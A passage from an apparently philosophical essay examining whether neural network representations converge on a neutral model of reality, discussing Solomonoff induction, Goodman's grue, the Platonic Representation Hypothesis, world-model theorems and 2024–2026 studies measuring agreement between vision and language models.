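where S runs over all effective sources, and W is an effective assignment of positive weights to them. Any such mixture is reliable, for a reason that has nothing to do with simplicity. The sum is at least as large as each of its terms, so P(x) ≥ W(S) S(x). The total log-loss of the mixture is therefore at most −log₂ W(S) bits above that of S, however long the sequence. If the true source has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most 10 extra bits in total. Exchange the weights of a simple source and a baroque one, and the guarantee still holds, with only the two bounds exchanged.

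The method works on effective sources because it gives all of them some weight from the start. Sterkenburg concludes that the method's apparent preference for simplicity is the assumption that the source is effective, and that an argument relying on this assumption can't justify Occam's razor.

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly. In the later chapter, Sterkenburg generalises an argument by Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. Given any such predictor, one can build a computable sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. This applies to any predictor that runs on a computer, including neural networks.

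Supporters of Solomonoff prediction can answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. They can answer the objection that it depends on the choice of universal machine by pointing out that versions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these two replies can't be combined, because different computable approximations need not converge.

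### Natural kinds and natural properties

If weights are unavoidable, perhaps they come from evolution. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered the grue puzzle this way in *Natural Kinds* (1969). He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that this sense groups green things together but not grue things. It is a fairly good guide because creatures that kept generalising wrongly tended to die before they could reproduce.

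Quine's answer explains why nobody is tempted by grue, but its weights come from survival and reproduction, which is a task. He also thought these weights need correcting. Colour matters a great deal in human perception and helps in finding food, yet he considered it "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Science replaces intuitive groupings with better ones. For example, zoologists now group marsupial mice with kangaroos instead of with other mice. The new grouping is better for explaining anatomy and descent, but an owl hunting for food has little reason to use it.

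David Lewis made a stronger claim in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He agreed with Watanabe that there is a property for every set of things, but held that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. The mass and charge of particles are plausible examples. Things that share these properties are objectively alike. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how directly they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. Lewis wanted this distinction partly to block a trick much like the computer V. For any theory, however complicated, one can introduce a predicate F that is true of all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds. The theory then shrinks to "everything is F". Lewis therefore required that a theory's simplicity be measured in a vocabulary of natural properties.

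If Lewis is right, green and grue are not on a par, and V is objectively a bad choice of machine. But this would help the defender of neutrality less than one might expect. Suppose that shape, colour and position are all equally natural and match is not. That excludes the bottom row of the table above, but a 2-bit memory still has to drop one of the three natural properties. Dropping any one of them loses 1/3 of a bit, and naturalness doesn't determine which one to drop. A training loss also contains no term for naturalness, so one would need a separate argument that lowering the loss leads a model to natural properties. That argument would most likely come from the statistics of the data.

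### Weights from the world's own statistics

In the three-bit world all eight states are equally likely, so its statistics provide no basis for weighting shape above match. Real data are much less symmetrical, and that asymmetry might determine the weights.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996), a well-known result against universal learning, gives equal weight to every possible labelling. Suppose a learner has seen yes-or-no labels for seven of the eight states and must guess the eighth. There are 256 possible labellings, one for each of Watanabe's properties, because each labelling picks out a set of states. Whatever the seven labels are, one labelling continues them with a yes and another with a no. Averaged over all labellings, every method of guessing is therefore right exactly half the time, including methods that prefer simple labellings. The theorem proves this for binary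 classification in general.

The best reply is that real datasets are not typical of those in the average over all labellings. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly all the datasets in that average are incompressible. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. By contrast, when they used trained networks to compress the labels of several real tabular and image datasets, the result was in most cases far smaller than a direct list of the labels, even counting the bits needed to store the network.

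They also found that networks share this preference for compressible data. They turned tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, one pixel per column, and gave them to small convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still predicted the labels well, and an error bound based on how compressible the trained networks were came close to their actual error. In another experiment they generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to them. This probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences far more often than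 chance would.

These results are good evidence that the no-free-lunch average poorly describes the problems people give to networks, but they don't establish a language-independent measure of simplicity. The researchers in the GPT-3 experiment defined complexity using addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence, and a different set of operations would rank some sequences differently. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that random networks favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. He finds this result interesting but objects to treating it as a sign of a universal simplicity. Every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every predictor prefers simplicity in some sense, and we still need to explain why this particular preference suits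 this particular data.

Extending the three-bit world shows how statistics can supply weights and what those weights depend on. Suppose the object also has a texture, which is rough for 90% of circles and 10% of squares. Two bells each ring for 90% of matching objects and 10% of the others, with independent errors. The earlier 2-bit codes must now predict any other recorded variables.

| Also on record | Loss when keeping shape and position | Loss when keeping match and position |
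|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Texture and one bell | 1.47 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Texture and both bells | 2.15 bits | 1.94 bits |

In the first row, the data favour shape over match without anyone having ranked the two, because shape helps to predict something else on record and match doesn't. This breaks Goodman's symmetry, as the defender hoped. But adding one bell to the record restores the tie, and adding a second makes match the better thing to remember. The rows describe the same object and differ only in what somebody decided to record about it and how many times.

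This reply therefore succeeds only if nobody selected the distribution that supplies the weights. The datasets that Goldblum and colleagues used don't meet this condition, because someone thought clicks and flight delays were worth recording, and people who build datasets usually choose labels they expect the inputs to predict. It is also hard to say what an unselected distribution would be. A sample of the universe by volume would be almost entirely nearly empty space, and a sample of its ordinary matter by mass would be mostly hydrogen and helium. A model trained on either would learn very little about emeralds, and someone would still have to choose between volume and mass.

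## The argument that many tasks leave only one representation

Perhaps nobody needs to choose the weights in advance. If a network has to solve enough different problems, only one representation might work for all of them, whatever its designers cared about. Huh and colleagues use a version of this idea to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and they expect networks' representations to converge even when their training objectives, data and kinds of input differ.

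The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here the photographs and sentences in training data are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the things outside the cave. The researchers compare networks that use different coordinates by looking at each network's kernel, the table of similarities it assigns to pairs of inputs. On this definition, a language model and a vision model have the same representation if the language model gives the words "apple" and "orange" the same similarity that the vision model gives pictures of the two fruits, and likewise for every other pair.

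The hypothesis claims that all capable networks end up alike, and that what they share is a model of the events behind the data. A defender of neutrality needs the further claim that this common endpoint doesn't depend on anyone's decision about what to train on.

### Three pressures towards agreement

Every extra task excludes some representations. In 2024, Cao and Yamins called this the contravariance principle, which says that harder goals have fewer solutions. The three-bit world has 4,140 possible representations, one for each way to sort its eight states into groups. Each task eliminates the groupings that merge states that must be told apart to perform it.

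| Tasks to solve | Groupings that suffice |
|---|---|
| None | 4,140 |
| Shape | 225 |
| Shape and colour | 16 |
| Shape, colour and match | 16 |
| Shape, colour and position | 1 |

The principle holds, but the number of tasks matters less than which tasks they are. Adding match to shape and colour rules out no groupings, because shape and colour already determine match. Adding position leaves only the lossless grouping, which keeps all eight states apart. Suppose one laboratory trains a network on shape, colour and match, and another trains one on shape, position and whether the object is a circle on the left or a square on the right. Each laboratory has three tasks and 16 adequate groupings, but only the lossless grouping is adequate for both. If both networks simplify as far as their tasks allow, they learn different representations.

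Even if the tasks leave only one grouping of the states, they can leave more than one kernel. We could place the eight states at the corners of a cube whose edges stand for shape, colour and position, or one whose edges stand for match, colour and position. Both cubes keep every state distinct, but the red circle on the left has different neighbours in each. A task constrains these distances only if the network has to compute the answer in a limited way. For example, no weighted sum of the shape and colour coordinates separates matches from mismatches, so a network limited to weighted sums could not use the first cube for this task.

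In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove theorems under conditions of this kind about two networks that have similar layered architectures and solve the same task. They measure the task's difficulty by the number of units it forces a layer to use. For a common type of unit, "used" means that some inputs switch the unit on and others switch it off, and that its output affects the next layer. Suppose that, at two neighbouring layers, a linear map plus a shift turns one network's vectors into the other's. If the task forces a layer of 100 units to use at least 80, then at least 80 of them match individual units in the other network, up to a change of scale. They also prove that, if minimal networks agree linearly at the last layer and the task is hard enough, the agreement extends back through the earlier layers.

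These are strong results about networks trained on the same task, and they apply most directly to networks that are as small as the task permits. They make it less surprising that two good image classifiers learn similar representations, but they don't imply that a network trained on a different hard task would learn the same representation.

Huh and colleagues, by contrast, expect networks' representations to agree more as the networks get larger. Two small networks may be unable to reach the best representation and can settle on different approximations to it, while two large ones can both reach it. In the toy world, for example, 105 codes tie for the lowest loss on the whole state when there is room for only 2 bits, but there is a single best grouping when there is room for 3 bits.

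But this argument starts from the premise that a globally optimal representation exists, and it leads to one endpoint only if different objectives share that optimum. The contrastive learner trained on recoloured views, for example, ignores colour at its optimum, while one trained on views that move the object would ignore position. Extra capacity brings each learner closer to its own optimum but doesn't bring the two optima closer together.

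A larger network can also fit the same data in many more ways, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore rely on deep networks' bias towards simple fits, which they expect to be stronger in bigger models. This bias comes partly from training techniques that penalise large parameters and partly, as experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest, from the networks themselves. For it to leave only one representation, the order of solutions by simplicity must be the same across architectures, and one solution must be the simplest. The merging recipe provides a single simplest solution only for a given target.

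Huh and colleagues also suggest that a model of reality might be simple because the fundamental laws of nature are. I think this is the weakest part of the argument. Simple laws can govern very complicated arrangements of matter, and most of what a language model has to predict, such as the next word of a divorce settlement, depends on those arrangements.

### From events to a table of similarities

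The three pressures don't specify the endpoint, so Huh and colleagues derive one for an idealised world. They describe this endpoint as just one candidate.

The world in their derivation is a sequence of discrete events, z₁ to z_T, drawn from some unknown distribution. An observation turns each event into something measurable, such as an image or a word, and it does so one-to-one: every event has exactly one image, and no two events share an image. The next step is to count how often two observations a and b fall within a window of w steps of each other:

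P_co(a,b) ∝ Σ P(x_t = a and x_t′ = b), summed over all t, t′ with |t − t′| ≤ w.

A contrastive learner then sees pairs of observations. A fraction q of them are true pairs, drawn from P_co, and the others consist of two observations drawn independently. The learner has to judge which kind of pair it has. Under log-loss, its best possible score for a pair is the log of the odds that the pair is true, which by Bayes' rule is

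log [ P_co(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + log [ q / (1 − q) ].

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, the log of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair, and it is zero if half of the pairs are true. In that case, if "dog" occurs near "wolf" four times as often as it would by chance, the odds that the pair is true are four to one, and the log of the odds is 2 bits.

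The learner computes its score as the inner product of two vectors, f(a)·f(b), so at the optimum

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a,b) + c.

The kernel is then the table of PMI values, up to a constant. Other common contrastive losses give the same table, possibly on a different scale. Because observations correspond one-to-one with events, two images occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do the two corresponding words. A vision model and a language model that both reach their optimum therefore have the same kernel, although neither was trained on the other's data.

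This requires vectors whose inner products reproduce the whole table, and not every table allows that. The researchers prove that such vectors exist when different events never occur together more often than chance and each event occurs near itself often enough. They call this condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed.

I think the derivation is the most useful part of the paper because it shows where choices enter. One such choice is the size of the window. In a record of which season each day belongs to, with years of 365 days, a one-week window makes winter days occur mostly with other winter days and never with summer days. If the window instead extends 182 days on either side, it covers exactly one year, so every season occurs with every other exactly as often as expected by chance. The PMI is then zero for all pairs, and an optimal learner can give all four seasons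 the same vector.

The frequency of events matters at least as much. Suppose "dog" occurs with "wolf" four times as often as chance and with "sofa" at chance in a collection of field guides, and the figures are reversed in a collection of household captions. The three words are equally common in both.

| Training collection | PMI of dog and wolf | PMI of dog and sofa | Nearest neighbour of "dog" |
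|---|---|---|---|
| Field guides | 2 bits | 0 bits | wolf |
| Household captions | 0 bits | 2 bits | sofa |
| Half of each | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits | tie |
| 60% field guides, 40% captions | 1.49 bits | 1.14 bits | wolf |

Both original learners can reach their optimum exactly, so more training or capacity would not make them agree. For example, suppose each of the three words makes up 5% of a collection and occurs near itself eight times as often as chance, while "wolf" occurs near "sofa" at the rate expected by chance. If the remaining 85% of the text counts as a single other event, four-dimensional vectors can reproduce the table. The learners also disagree about nearest neighbours. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, report that this is the part of the measured agreement between models that largely survives correction for model size.

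Each collection is partial, so a model of reality should arguably learn from both. Which word is nearer to "dog" then depends on the mixture, and the two words tie only if the collections have equal shares. A more promising answer is that language models read whole passages, so they can tell field guides from captions, adjust their predictions, and avoid giving "dog" one fixed set of neighbours. But this answer gives up the single table of similarities between events that the derivation was supposed to produce.

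The table also leaves out much of what a model of the world would need. Suppose the events are notes on an object's shape, its colour and whether the two match. "Circle" and "red" occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, as do "circle" and "match", and "red" and "match", so the PMI of each pair is zero. Yet any two of the notes determine the third. Huh and colleagues claim only that the kernel represents "certain pairwise statistics" of the distribution over events.

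The one-to-one assumption is the least realistic. A picture of an apple usually shows whether it is red or green, but the word "apple" does not. The researchers also note that language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. For such cases they propose a weaker hypothesis, that two models agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models. But if the inputs share only part of their information, the models can agree only about that part, and whoever writes the captions influences what it contains.

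Some evidence indicates that these choices matter less in practice than the dog example suggests. The researchers computed the PMI of colours from pixels at most four pixels apart in a set of small photographs. They also measured distances between 20 colour words in two language models. When they converted each set of distances into a three-dimensional map, both the photographs and the text gave roughly the same arrangement as human colour perception, even though a few pixels and a sentence are very different windows. However, colour may be an unusually favourable case, because ordinary colour words correspond fairly closely to regions of the visible range, and few communities have reason to reorganise that range. The same agreement about which crimes are alike would be more surprising.

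### Why general competence requires a world model

Another argument for a common endpoint is that if an agent does well enough at enough tasks, its behaviour may have to contain an accurate model of its environment, regardless of how engineers trained it.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a lamp will be on, and somebody switches the lamp on by hand in a known fraction of cases. If an optimal agent changes its bet from "off" to "on" when the fraction passes 3/8, then the lamp must otherwise be on in 1/5 of cases, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/2. Anyone who can observe the agent's bets can therefore work out this probability. The proof combines many such points where the bet changes to reconstruct which variables cause which others,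 and with what probabilities.

The theorem relies on the demanding assumption that the agent chooses optimally after every mixture of local changes to the environment, meaning changes to one variable that don't depend on the values of the others. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its payoff, and it excludes some finely tuned environments. If the agent is only nearly optimal, one can still recover an approximate model, but it may lack some weak causal links.

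The result matters for neutrality because it covers only the variables that influence the agent's payoff, directly or through other variables. If the payoff depends on the lamp, the lamp depends on shape and colour, and position affects none of these, then a perfectly robust agent can ignore position. Richens and Everitt show that a causal model learned for one payoff would also work for any other payoff defined on the same variables. But the original payoff still determines which variables the agent must model under the theorem.

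Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the changing environment with changing goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as visiting one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition, from a given state and action to a given next state, with an error of at most

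√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

One can extract a transition's probability P from the agent by offering it a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making the transition happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of P. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 1/2, the error is at most 0.075. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without learning about some rare transitions.

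The proof uses only a small subset of the goals, so their range is less extreme than it looks. But their length is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the environment's state, and shows that a much narrower family of goals is enough.

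These theorems make it hard to maintain that a generally competent agent could know nothing about how its environment works. But they take the list of states as given and draw the goals from it, so they don't settle how to divide the environment into states. Suppose the object in the toy world changes over time, and its colour doesn't affect how its shape or position changes. One could describe this world with eight states or, leaving out colour, with four. Both descriptions can satisfy the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, which then guarantees an eight-state model in one case and a four-state model in the other. Researchers who build such models seem to accept this. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model should capture "selected properties relevant to its intended purpose", and different models may represent different components of the world.

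Huh and colleagues similarly restrict their claim to systems optimised to do well on many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either could do better with a shortcut that has no counterpart in reality than with a general model.

### An ideal reality or a shared practice

Huh and colleagues also warn that agreement between models could have a social explanation. Researchers often want AI systems that reason and perform as people do, and this preference could make systems converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Available hardware favours some designs over others, which could also push systems in the same direction. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. That would be welcome, but a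 model at the endpoint would still have those biases.

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, develops these doubts into a different interpretation of the hypothesis. It accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics of kernels but rejects the conclusion about an ideal reality. A kernel contains only relations between inputs, and the PMI derivation ends with a statistic about which observations occur together in the data. The derivation does not require an ideal object behind that statistic.

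The alternative, relational reading draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that the things we call games have overlapping similarities but perhaps no single feature in common. On this reading, categories in general are useful compressions held together by such family resemblances. Representations of pictures and words line up because people use both in the same activities, within limits set by the physical world. The models converge on a "relational system of use", and since people's activities change, the shared geometry reflects only one period.

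This seems right about the mathematics. Huh and colleagues themselves allow an event to be "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". The derivation works just as well under that definition, so it can't by itself show that the models have recovered anything beyond the statistics of the observations.

A realist can reply that those statistics have causes. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because surfaces are continuous and light falls on them fairly evenly, not because of any human convention. The relational reading also includes physical constraints, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the shared structure those constraints explain. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the existing evidence is not enough to settle this. They accept that models of text, images, sound and brain activity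 share a structure, but point out that people produced all the data under human conditions on Earth. The structure could come from the physical world, from the way human brains process information, from local environments or from the algorithms that compute the vectors.

It can also be unclear what a representation represents. Suppose a unit in a network responds to dogs and also, at dusk, to wolves. The unit might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dogs, or wolves at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlated responses, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, can't resolve it. Even if two networks responded identically, both interpretations would remain possible. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a more active,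 task-based account of representation. Purposes would then help determine what the shared representation is about.

Still, the realist could win this argument without establishing neutrality. If "dog" occurs with "wolf" four times as often as chance in a set of field guides, that is an objective fact about the world, which anyone can check by counting. But it also depends on what someone decided to put in those guides.

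## How far trained models agree, and what their agreement shows

In the derivation by Huh and colleagues, a learner trained on field guides and one trained on household captions can learn different tables of similarities. Actual models train on much larger and more mixed collections, so such differences might largely cancel out. Since 2024 several groups have tried to measure whether this happens, often with the same models and the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The groups have reached different conclusions, partly because they compare the tables in different ways.

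### Two measures of agreement

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole kernels. It first shifts each set of vectors so that their average is zero, and then computes

CKA(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²),

where Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the similarities of items i and j in the two representations after the shift. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional to each other and 0 if the two sets of vectors are uncorrelated. Rotating a representation or changing its overall scale makes no difference.

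To compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score for two representations, one lists each item's k nearest other items in each representation and finds the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all items, so it ignores the sizes of the similarities.

Both measures give 2/3 for the two cubes from the three-bit world, which differ only in whether the third edge stands for shape or for match. CKA is 2/3 because the cubes share two of their three edges. For the neighbour score with k = 3, a state's neighbours are the states at the other ends of its three edges. In both cubes, the red circle on the left is next to the red square on the left and the red circle on the right. Its third neighbour is the blue circle on the left in one cube and the blue square on the left in the other, so the cubes share two of its three neighbours.

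CKA and the nearest-neighbour score often disagree. Suppose two models both place 500 indoor photographs far from 500 outdoor ones, but arrange the photographs within each group independently at random. If the gap between the groups is 20 times the typical spread in each of ten other directions, CKA is about 0.999, while the score for ten neighbours is only 0.02. Conversely, distorting all the distances while preserving their order doesn't change any photograph's nearest neighbours but can lower CKA considerably.

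### The evidence of 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They ran the models on photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset and grouped them by how well they did on a standard set of other vision tasks. Models that solved more of these tasks agreed more with each other than weaker models did.

To compare vision and language, the researchers gave a vision model pictures from Wikipedia and gave a language model the captions. The neighbour score then measured how often pictures that were close together in the vision model's representation had captions that were close together in the language model's. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and better vision models agreed more with language models. This trend is the best-known evidence for the Platonic hypothesis.

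The level of agreement was much less impressive than the trend. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. This means a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the representations.

The same comparison suggests that training goals affect how far models agree. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. That agreement fell after the CLIP models were further trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories.

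### Subtracting what chance would give

Unrelated representations also score above zero. If we shuffle n items in one representation, so that each is paired with a random item in the other, the neighbour score averages k/(n − 1), and CKA averages

√(d_A d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. For the two cubes both averages are 3/7, which makes the observed 2/3 look more modest. For 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, the average neighbour score is about 0.01 whatever the size of the models. The average CKA is 0.05 if both representations spread their items evenly over 50 dimensions, and 0.39 if they do so over 400.

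Larger models tend to have wider layers, which can raise their CKA even if their representations are no more alike. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 pairs that could score high by chance, while models with 24 and 60 layers give 1,440.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by repeating the whole procedure, including the search over layers, on shuffled pairings. They take as their threshold τ a score that the shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score s to

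(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For another global measure, which rotates one set of vectors onto the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

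These correlations describe how scores change as models improve, not how high the scores are. A neighbour score that rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.15 can have a correlation of nearly 1 with capability even though the two models disagree about most neighbours.

### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend, because the highest observed score and the highest chance score may come from different layers.

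Suppose a small model has one layer with a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, and another with a CKA of 0.42 and a chance level of 0.40. In a larger model, the first layer has a CKA of 0.55 and the same chance level, and the second has a CKA of 0.52 and a chance level of 0.50. If we treat these chance levels as thresholds and calibrate only the layer with the higher CKA, the score rises from 0.44 in the small model to 0.50 in the larger one. If we calibrate the maximum over layers, we compare the highest CKA with the highest chance level, which is 0.50 against 0.40 in the small model and 0.55 against 0.50 in the larger one, and the score falls from 0.17 to 0.10.

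Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between model size and agreement with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
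| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the largest chance level among the layers. Pythia's trend remained because its observed score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers compared only middle layers or only last layers, the calibrated trend did not change sign in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This seems right, but it does not restore the original evidence for global convergence. Calibrating the maximum is a reasonable way to test whether a search over many layers found more agreement than chance would produce, but a poor way to measure how agreement grows in the layers that agree best. The replacement evidence is also thin, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each in this test, so even a perfect ordering by size would not be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each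 pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted.

A more troubling result of theirs concerns the way Huh and colleagues clip unusually large values before comparing vectors, so that a few coordinates don't dominate the distances. With clipping, and after subtracting the chance average, agreement in the middle layers of BLOOMZ trended upward with model size (0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score). Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Clipping may well be sensible, but it is a decision about how much some coordinates should count, and here it determined whether larger models appeared to agree more or less.

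### Broad categories and close neighbours

The neighbour score survives calibration, but it also depends on the number of items to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. Among 1,024 pictures, its ten nearest neighbours may include anything with wheels, because the collection holds nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption that names the same make. Both choices are reasonable, and they differ because the vision model's similarities depend more on pose and the language model's depend more on make.

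Koepke and colleagues kept 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the collection from which each model's nearest neighbours were drawn. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement score for ten neighbours was 0.135 with the original collection and 0.008 with 15 million pairs. The lower score is still thousands of times higher than chance, but most queries had no shared neighbour. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement in the earlier work was agreement about fairly broad categories.

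Shi and colleagues respond that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as a collection grows, so some of the fall comes from the change of scale. That is true, but in their own experiment with up to 16,384 captioned photographs, the size of the fall depended heavily on what kind of models they compared.

| Pair of models | Typical fall in the ten-neighbour score when the collection doubles |
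|---|---|
| Two copies of one language model with different random seeds | 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated representations | 50% |

Koepke and colleagues similarly found that models of the same kind kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in their larger collections. So models can agree at a fine-grained level, and this agreement fails mainly between vision and language.

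One explanation is that captions leave out too much. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions did bring the two kinds of model closer, but the improvement stopped at somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then CKA was at 83–92% of the level that two vision models reach with each other, while a measure that compares the order of all the distances was at only 51–58%. Different language models agreed closely with each other on how to order photographs within a category, as judged from their captions, so this order was not just noise. The modalities each had a consistent fine structure, but the structures differed. (Gemini still had to decide what to put into 500 words, so the test doesn't fully separate the limits of language from the choices of the captioner.)

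Measured agreement also falls when items don't come in one-to-one pairs. Koepke and colleagues used data with 11 generated captions for each photograph, or 12 generated pictures for each text, and the usual neighbour score fell as they added more captions or pictures. The drop comes partly from a flaw in the score. If a collection contains a dozen pictures for one caption, each picture's nearest neighbours are likely to be other versions of the same scene, while the caption's nearest neighbours must belong to different scenes. A version of the score that adjusts for this remained stable.

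The trend among newer models is less clear than the 2024 results suggested. Koepke and colleagues used 55 language models to test whether the line fitted to the original models predicted how well later ones agree with vision models. When language models were scored on reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted agreement less accurately than the newer models' average agreement did, because agreement had levelled off. When they were scored on two measures of ordinary language prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models in this test did not improve along with the language models, so agreement might still rise if both improved.

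Models may also share a global structure that is weaker than matching distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. Across the 204 pairs of models, the share of links that two trees had in common closely tracked the neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968), and larger models generally shared more links. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally.

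They then required the models to agree on distances as well. A shared link whose length differs by 10% between the models keeps 91% of its weight under the most lenient setting and 39% under the next. The trees kept 83% of their calibrated agreement under the most lenient setting, 35% under the next and 5.5% under the third. The trend with model size also flattened as the requirement grew stricter. This fits what Gröger and colleagues had found about distances between neighbours.

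The spanning trees may capture less global structure than they appear to. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees. Nearly all pairs of models agreed on the other links, which connect separate clusters, more often than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that larger models agreed on them more.

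The experiments support agreement between trained models on broad categories and some shared neighbours, but the derivation of a common endpoint required agreement on the whole kernel.

### Untrained networks also agree

If training leads models towards a common picture of the world, trained models should agree more than untrained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested this with 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions of the models with random parameters. The neighbour score was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592 for untrained ones.

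The networks have similar architectures and are given the same problems, so their tables of similarities can be alike even before training. The problems also come from four test sets with different formats, and the tables may agree just because every network separates one format from another, as in the example with indoor and outdoor photographs. Shuffling the pairings would not remove this kind of agreement, because it reflects real features of the text.

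The similarity that remains after training could be a residue of shared architecture and shared data, as Usama and Chang interpret it, or training could have removed most of the original similarity and replaced it with something the models learned in common. The averages are consistent with both explanations, but they show that a raw CKA of 0.6 between two language models is not evidence that training made them more similar.

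The models agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones, so agreement was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. In mathematics, however, the models agreed more on the easier problems. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic but many ways to reach the right answer about science or everyday life.

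### Other explanations of the agreement

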